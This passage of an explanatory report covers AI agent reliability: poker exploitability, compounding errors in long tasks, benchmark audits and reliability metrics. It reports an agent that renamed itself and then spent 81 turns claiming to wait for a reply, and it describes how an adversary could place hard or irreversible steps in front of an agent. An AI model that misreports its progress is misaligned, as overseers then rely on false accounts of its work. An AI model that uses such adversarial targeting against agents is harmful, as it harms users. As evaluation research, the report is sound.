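The tournament results give a useful lower bound on a model's exploitability only when the model loses. A best response would win at least as much as the average opponent did, and the mirrored deals give neither side an advantage. So GPT-5 mini's exploitability is at least about 95 big blinds per 100 hands, which is worse than folding every hand. The results give no useful bound for GPT-5.2, which had a winning record against all nine opponents. Slumbot had also done well against its rivals before Lisý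 and Bowling found it to be highly exploitable. GPT-5.2's opponents could adapt within a sequence of 100 hands, helped by seeing the cards, but they had to start again in the next sequence. None of them could query GPT-5.2 for its probabilities or train against it for thousands of hands.

### Language models against a near-perfect player

Provost and colleagues tested language models against one much stronger opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt to the other player. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the researchers adjusted the scores to remove much of the luck. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.4 came second, losing 17.8, and the older GPT-4 lost 136.

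Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that a perfect player would never take and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely, such as bluffing with every jack in Kuhn poker. Their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI does not exploit bad frequencies.

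They think the models are probably highly exploitable as well. The models tend to decide hand by hand instead of considering the whole range of hands they might hold, and they mix their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI does. When an opponent raises before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands, so a re-raise largely reveals its hand. Foster's experiment measured the same sort of predictability in matching pennies, a game with only two actions.

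Slumbot's results suggest that even players with the smaller losses could be highly exploitable. A version of Slumbot lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022, slightly more than GPT-5.3 did. An earlier version had an exploitability of at least 402 big blinds per 100 hands. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3 is equally exploitable, but a loss of around 20 to a near-perfect player doesn't rule it out.

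Other recent studies also rely on winnings. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) measures the chips that language models win against four older kinds of poker algorithm. Calculating exploitability exactly should be feasible in small games. Estimating a model's strategy for one player from 100 replies per situation would take 600 queries in Kuhn poker and 46,800 in Leduc. The model would have to treat each hand separately, because a strategy that depends on earlier hands makes the game much larger.

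### Exploitability of algorithms that language models write

In three small games, Li and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of programs written by a language model. They had selected the programs by their results against a benchmark opponent, which their system replaces whenever progress stalls. The new search method reduced exploitability even though they had not selected for it. Adding move suggestions and position estimates, also written by the language model, lowered it to 0.91 chips a hand in Leduc poker.

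Adding another component, which estimated an opponent's hidden cards from their earlier actions, raised exploitability to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Such estimates can help against ordinary opponents, who tend to bet more with good cards, but a best-response opponent can choose actions that make the estimates wrong.

In a separate project, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) made low exploitability the goal from the start. The work began with *counterfactual regret minimisation*, the family of methods behind most strong poker programs. These methods repeatedly play a game against themselves, record the regret for each action (how much better it would have done), and shift probability towards actions with high regret. The average strategy approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A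 language model rewrote the update rules, and the researchers kept the versions whose strategies were least exploitable in four training games.

The resulting algorithm had the lowest exploitability of the algorithms compared in 15 of 18 games and was in the top three in the rest. It still overfitted somewhat to its training games. A simpler version with only three of its main ideas did worse on those games but slightly better on new ones. Some of the 18 games have three or four players, and in those games low exploitability does not guarantee a player any particular result.

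### The price of playing safe

A player who never deviates from equilibrium wins less than they could against weak opponents. The near-perfect Leduc strategy that Timbers and colleagues tested won only 30% of what could be won from the trained agent. In a tournament full of weak players, a player who exploits them may deserve to finish first, and Grok 4's large wins may partly come from doing so. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) scores a poker agent by comparing its winnings from each opponent with what a best response would have won.

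A player who exploits an opponent becomes more exploitable, but the gain and the exploitability grow at different rates. A *restricted response* is calculated as if the opponent will follow a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise play as well as possible. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the prediction. Against one weak opponent in Leduc poker, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* found that setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

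The paper's agent starts at equilibrium and counts how often its opponent takes each action. Once it has good statistical evidence of a habit, it calculates a restricted response. Before using this response, it computes the response's exact exploitability and rejects it if that exceeds a set limit. A wrong prediction can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its exploitability over the limit. Against 24 scripted Leduc opponents, it eventually gained 6.2 times as much as a more cautious agent that waited for proof that exploiting an opponent would be profitable. Switching at random between equilibrium play and a best response was far riskier, with an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand instead of 0.15.

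The agent depends on exact calculation, which is impossible in full no-limit hold'em. Local best response and trained adversaries can show that a strategy exceeds the limit, but not that it stays within it.

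## Long tasks with no opponent

In Go, chess and poker, an opponent can punish a system's mistakes. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by acting and reading the results. It can fail even without an opponent, because a long task gives it many chances to make an error that ruins the outcome.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. It completes 36.6% of 100-step tasks when p is 99%, and 90.5% when p is 99.9%.

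The *horizon length* is the number of steps at which the success rate falls to some chosen level s, usually 50%. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Horizon length at 50% | Horizon length at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 | 105 |
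| 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenth of the errors means ten times the length. Improving from 99% to 99.9% achieves this, but raises the score on a single-step test by only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress appear to slow down while the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

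### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that is hard only because it is long. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model gets all the knowledge from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the steps.

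The main test used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Qwen3-32B's result implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, so first-turn accuracy was a poor predictor of later accuracy.

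Larger models lasted longer, even though smaller ones could do a single step. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up words, or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up each number.

### Errors that breed errors

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if it changes the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so an early error does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, chose what share of them to make wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

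Even when the history contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which after a list of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

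Reasoning models largely avoided the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help them approach each turn afresh. Asking the Gemma3 models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect.

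Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so quickly. On that measure, a run counts as failed from its first mistake, and until then the model has no errors of its own to copy. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where an agent could still recover from a mistake, because it makes further errors more likely.

### How far models get

Sinha and colleagues compared reasoning models by giving them many words at once and finding the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The results are from September 2025. The last column shows the accuracy per step that would produce each result if errors were independent.

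| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their implied step scores differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Without writing out their working, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words.

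Models have improved a great deal since then. The best-known current measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and uses human working time instead of steps. A model's time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

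A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a system with a 40-hour time horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% and only 35 minutes at 99%. Real failure rates are less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

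Models also have limits other than task length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

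### Are the errors independent?

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are spread evenly. If they are not, the same average accuracy can give a very different result. In each of these invented cases, the agent gets 99% of its steps right on tasks of 100 steps, and any error ruins the task.

| Where the errors fall | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Every step has an independent 1% chance of error | 36.6% |
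| Every task contains one step that the agent always gets wrong | 0% |
| One task in 100 goes wrong at every step, and the rest are perfect | 99% |

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent errors a "useful null model", a baseline for comparison and not an established law. They think the evidence suggests that runs either go fine or derail completely. Their main example is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for its records, and nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers them.

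*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. It gave 19 models office-style jobs in simulated web services, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the longest chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on nine of the eleven simulated services, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Wan and colleagues excluded the other two services because no model completed their longest chains.

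Some of this gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps that the end depends on, so a 20-subtask chain does not contain 20 separately graded steps. The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine services, which accounted for 169 of the 219 failed runs. The models completed about 11% of the chains in those two services and 92% in the other seven. In nearly all of those 169 runs, the model did the work correctly but got the final answer wrong, for example by leaving out a field.

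Errors can also become more frequent as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Harder steps near the end may explain some of that fall. The type of error may change too. Across more than 3,100 runs, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks grew longer. A test of short tasks would mostly miss these failures.

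### Steps that a model consistently gets wrong

The clearest evidence of uneven errors comes from a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. With n pieces on each side, the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh conversation that showed only the current position. This prevented self-conditioning, because its earlier moves were hidden from the model. The error rate was close to zero on most steps, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few steps of the larger puzzles.

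A common remedy for random errors is to ask the same question several times and take a vote. Pushkin and Abbé kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead. If the model gives the right answer with probability q and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − q) ÷ q)ᵏ)

Voting makes a model more likely to return the answer it already tends to give. With q at 90% and a required lead of three, voting picks the right answer 99.9% of the time. With q at 40% and the same lead, it does so only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers this to under 2%.

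GPT-5.2's results on whole puzzles show the effect of these steps.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | Success with one answer per step | Success with voting | Success with LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly all of the 288-move puzzles but none of the 255-move puzzles. No formula based only on length and average accuracy could produce that pattern.

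The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's own method. When the sampled answers disagree, the method has the model predict the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one. A wrong move may then lead to a contradiction that the model can spot and correct. But the method skips this check when all the first answers agree, so a mistake the model makes every time would go undetected. The hard steps differed between models, so a second model might catch some of these mistakes.

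Both OpenAI models ran at a low reasoning setting, and none of the models could use tools. A model that can write and run a program has a much easier way to solve this puzzle.

### Recovering from errors

The formula also assumes that every error is fatal, which is often false. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. On a customer-service test, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, and 8% of those steps were incorrect, or about one per run.

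Failed runs can also contain mostly good steps. On a test of calling software functions, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. The model with the lowest success rate overall, a small version of Qwen3, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. After an agent made a mistake, the annotators marked every step that depended on it as incorrect until the agent corrected the mistake, so an agent that stopped soon after its first mistake had fewer steps marked incorrect than one that carried on.

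An agent can add a checking step, but checking has costs as well as benefits. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) sets them out in a formula. Let c be the chance that the checker notices an error, r the chance that the agent then repairs it, f the chance that the checker objects to a correct step, and b the chance that the resulting "correction" breaks that step. The accuracy per step becomes

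p′ = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r

Checking helps only if it repairs more errors than it breaks correct steps, that is, if (1 − p) × c × r is greater than p × f × b. For example, a checker that repairs 60% of errors and breaks 0.4% of correct steps raises success over 100 steps from 36.6% to about 45% for an agent with 99% accuracy per step. For an agent with 99.9% accuracy, the same checker lowers success from 90.5% to about 64%, because the agent makes too few errors for the repairs to make up for the correct steps the checker breaks.

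Models are not always good at checking themselves. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, then filled their context windows and collapsed sooner than they did without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Agents also ignore evidence that something has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The fault behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because all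 of these runs failed, they can't show how often agents recover, but they do suggest that the agents could have avoided many failures with information they already had.

The same paper describes a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have let it try again, but would not have changed the account name back. By the paper's estimate, restoring the agent's state alone would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

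### What an adversary would change

In all these tests, an agent meets a hard step by chance, whereas an adversary would supply it on purpose. If people chose the size of the Checkers Jumping puzzle at random from the five in the table, GPT-5.2 with voting would solve 43% of the puzzles. An adversary would choose size 15 or 17, and the model would solve none. Loops are a hard step of the same kind for KataGo, and extra search often fails there much as extra votes fail here.

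Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of ordinary steps right, but only 40% of one kind of hard step that ordinary tasks almost never contain. An evaluator who tested it on ordinary tasks would predict a 90.5% success rate on 100-step tasks. The table shows what happens if an adversary can replace some of those steps with hard ones, assuming errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them.

| Hard steps in a 100-step task | Average share of steps right | Tasks completed |
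| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 36.2% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.9% |

The average measured on ordinary tasks no longer predicts the success rate, because the adversary decides how often the hard step appears. Making the agent more accurate on ordinary steps hardly helps. Even if the agent never made an error on an ordinary step, it would complete only 40% of the tasks with one hard step and 1% of those with five.

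An adversary can also target the agent's ability to recover. It would look for errors that the checker seldom notices, which makes c small in the formula for checking, or errors that the agent can't undo, such as a mistaken payment, which makes r small. An average repair rate measured on accidental errors would then overstate how often the agent recovers under attack.

The adversary still has to find a hard step and get it in front of the agent. The hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed from model to model, so a step that GPT-5.2 fails may not be hard for another model, and finding one takes practice against the model the adversary plans to attack. If the adversary controls some of what the agent reads, a long task makes it easier to present the hard step, because each reading is another chance to insert it.

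## Agents tested many times under injected faults

An agent that completes most of its tasks may still occasionally fail badly, and one run per task can't show how often. Researchers therefore run the same tasks many times, sometimes adding faults such as server errors. These tests can reveal bad runs that are hard to see in an average, but only if the agent makes the important decisions itself and the scoring program checks its work.

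ComtradeBench shows how both conditions can fail. An agent collects records modelled on trade statistics from a simulated online service, which returns them a page at a time. The agent must fetch every page, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the rest. Depending on the task, the service may repeat records, refuse requests that come too soon, return a server error or change the order of records between requests. A *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, determines the data and the faults, so the researchers know the right answer and can repeat any test.

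### How the original test hid every difference

On the original leaderboard, a Kimi model and a Claude model tied at 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. In *ComtradeBench*, the description released with the benchmark, MateFin took the script's score as confirmation that the test was "well-calibrated and solvable". Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later audited their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* and concluded that the leaderboard revealed almost nothing about the models.

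One reason was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. It retried failed requests, fetched the remaining pages, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the records. The model only filled in a few blanks. When Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the task with duplicates, all seven submitted identical records for each seed.

In a separate flaw, the scoring program compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent reported, although MateFin had described it as checking for "correct field values". It also gave credit for a log that mentioned retries, whether or not they had recovered any data. On a task with 2,345 records, the correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did the same number of records with invented identifiers. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

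### Repairing the harness and the scorer

Zhang and colleagues handed the decisions back to the model and compared its records with the true ones. Their new score, F₁, combines *precision*, the share of submitted records that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true records that the agent submitted:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that submits two-thirds of the true records and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F₁ of 0.8.

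They then tried each harness with each scorer on five seeds of the duplicates task. With the original harness, all seven models scored 0.987 under the old scorer and 1.000 under the new one, so replacing only the scorer showed no difference between them. Replacing only the harness separated the models, but the scores were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.948 and GPT-5 scored 0.768, although both had submitted every record correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.523 with no correct records. With both replaced, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama scored zero.

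The old scorer also changed the result of a preregistered experiment. The researchers had predicted that faults that worsen during a task would do more harm than constant faults of the same average intensity. Under the old scorer, this prediction held for GPT-5 by a margin of 0.011, but the records GPT-5 submitted were equally accurate in both conditions.

Scorers that rely only on the form of a submission and the agent's own report seem to be unusual. Of the nine benchmarks Zhang and colleagues examined, only ComtradeBench used one. The harness is a more common problem. On 15 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, switching between its four supplied harnesses changed GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%. Some of that difference may be chance, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 73% to 87% when one of its tests was repeated with no changes.

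### Four ways to measure bad runs

An average can hide an occasional zero even when the scorer is accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported three other measures. The *worst case* is the lowest score over the seeds tested. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is here the mean score over the worst 20% of runs. They define Reliability@τ as the share of runs that score at least a threshold τ, usually 0.9.

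A related measure, *pass^k*, comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, where an agent helps a simulated customer by looking up and changing records in a database. Programmers often use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code, because a programmer can test every attempt and keep one that works. A company answering customers needs the agent to get the same request right every time, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for one task is

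pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent runs one task ten times and scores 1.00 four times, 0.95 twice, and 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.00 once each. The table counts a score of 0.9 or more as a success.

| Measure (invented runs) | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 8.2 ÷ 10 | 0.82 |
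| Worst case | Lowest score | 0.00 |
| CVaR at 20% | (0.00 + 0.60) ÷ 2 | 0.30 |
| Share of runs at 0.9 or above | 7 ÷ 10 | 0.70 |
| pass^3 | C(7, 3) ÷ C(10, 3) = 35 ÷ 120 | 0.29 |

For the same runs, pass@3 is 0.99, because only one of the 120 possible sets of three runs contains no success.

The measures also differ in whether they reflect the severity of a failure. If the run that scored zero had scored 0.50 instead, the worst case would rise to 0.50 and CVaR to 0.55. The share above the threshold and pass^3 would stay the same, because they depend only on whether each run succeeded.

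When there are many tasks, pass^k also depends on how the failures are spread among them. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends treating a large gap like this as a warning that the runs may not be independent because they share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty.

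The runs also need to start from the same conditions. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the formula is valid when earlier attempts don't change anything for later ones. If one attempt has already issued a refund, for example, the next attempt would be a different task.

### What the averages concealed

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on five ComtradeBench tasks with the repaired harness and scorer, using ten seeds per task. The table covers all 50 runs per model. Some figures in the last two columns come from adding up the published scores of individual runs.

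| Model | Mean | Worst case | CVaR at 20% | Runs at 0.9 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 | 0.720 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 | 0.320 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 38% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero in every run.

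GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean score but fail in different ways. On the task that mixes several faults, GPT-5 submitted perfect records in six of ten runs and scored zero in one. Haiku scored 0.824 every time because it always missed about 30% of the records. Haiku has the better worst case and CVaR, while GPT-5 has more runs above 0.9. The better choice depends on whether a user would rather tolerate some missing records or an occasional empty result.

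GPT-5's worst case comes from a single run out of 50, which is too little evidence to show that Haiku is safer. If Haiku also had a 2% chance of scoring zero on each run, there would still be a 36% chance that none of its 50 runs scored zero.

The evidence about GPT-4o is much stronger. It scored zero in six of ten runs on the duplicates task, so Zhang and colleagues ran that task 30 times and read the transcripts. GPT-4o scored 1.0 in 14 runs and zero in 16. Every run began with a request for page 0, which the service rejected because its pages start at 1. In the 14 successful runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the other 16, it repeated the same request four to nine times, then submitted an empty file and reported in a log that it could not fetch the data.

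The service's error message was partly to blame, because it marked the bad request as worth retrying, just as it did for temporary faults. Once GPT-4o had the records, it removed the duplicates correctly every time, so its score of 0.4 on the duplicates task measured only how it recovers from a misleading error message. In the previous section's voting experiments, one hard step also decided the outcome of a long task.

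The repaired harness creates another problem by requiring the model to write out every record. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when a partial harness wrote them out for it, but submitted nothing usable when it had to write them out itself. Its zeros therefore don't show that it copes badly with faults. Zhang and colleagues excluded another task because its 750 records exceeded the models' output limits. Even a perfect agent could have scored no more than 0.26 or 0.46, depending on its limit.

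### The Princeton reliability study

Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and running code. From τ-bench, the Princeton researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. According to the study's online page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy.

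Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and injected faults into the tools. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their outcomes, the kinds of action taken, the order of those actions, and cost |
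| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, changes of format and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures, and does well on a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Let T be the number of tasks and pₜ the share of runs of task t that succeed. Then

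outcome consistency = (1 ÷ T) × the sum over all tasks of (2pₜ − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

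The metric deliberately ignores accuracy, so an agent that fails every task also has a perfect score. It is biased upwards when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every run has a true consistency of zero, but would score 0.2 on average after five runs, because it would pass or fail most runs of some tasks by luck. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier version, so figures from that version may not match the current formula.

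Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study's dashboard page *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks, with overall consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84.

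The overall score has risen slowly partly because of how it is calculated. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models already score close to the maximum for handling faults and changes of format, so those parts have little room to rise. Consistency can also fall as a model improves, because a task's consistency score drops from 1 to 0 when the model goes from always failing the task to solving it half the time. The study is good evidence that accurate agents can still be inconsistent, but its overall score is a poor measure of how much less reliability has improved than accuracy.

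The harness may also partly explain the high scores for handling faults. The researchers' software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries would fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls. Over 20 calls, it would have a 35% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 99% if the software did not retry. As in the original ComtradeBench, a model would get credit for retries that it never had to make.

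Rewording remained a bigger problem. The researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction with the same meaning, including typos and abbreviations like those real users might type. Several models did much worse on the reworded GAIA questions. The published score averages over the rewordings, but an adversary would look for the one that caused the most failures and keep using it.

### Why safety stays out of the average

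Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They calculate it separately as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.80, adding safety to the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.80 to about 0.85. Its rare severe violations would make it look more reliable than if nobody had measured safety at all.

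The researchers instead treat any fall in safety as a separate constraint, which an agent can't offset by doing well elsewhere. This is sensible, but the safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, although a user would probably much prefer it to one that occasionally deletes a customer's booking. Helpfully, the study also reports how many violations occurred at each level of severity. Severe violations were rare, and the most common problem was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These counts depend on how a language model identified and graded the violations.

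### Random faults are not an opponent

Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their study. Zhang and colleagues call ComtradeBench's conditions adversarial, and in one of its tasks the faults become more frequent as the agent makes progress. But the service follows a fixed rule and doesn't target a particular agent's weaknesses. An adversary facing GPT-4o would choose the duplicates task every time, lowering the model's mean from 0.805 to about 0.4.

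The worst case over a few seeds can also miss failures that an adversary would find. A failure with a 5% chance of occurring in each run has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten runs. More runs can only lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so a model tested on ten seeds will tend to look better than the same model tested on 1,000.

How useful a failure is to an adversary depends on whether the adversary can reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 only once on each seed of the mixed-fault task, so the cause of its single zero is unclear. If that seed's data and faults caused it, an adversary could present them again and make GPT-5 fail at will. If randomness in GPT-5's replies caused it, the adversary would have to keep trying until the failure happened again.

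## An AI shopkeeper and its customers

The faults in ComtradeBench followed a fixed rule, but a human customer can try one request after another and repeat whatever works. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where many of the customers enjoyed trying to make it fail. Later that year, Wall Street Journal journalists tried to make a similar shop fail and bankrupted it.

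### The shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first month of the shop, which was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, reordered goods and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also played the part of the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

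Claudius did some of the ordinary work competently. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It reordered goods that were running low and began taking pre-orders for unusual items after a customer suggested it. It also refused employees' requests for sensitive items and for instructions for making harmful substances.

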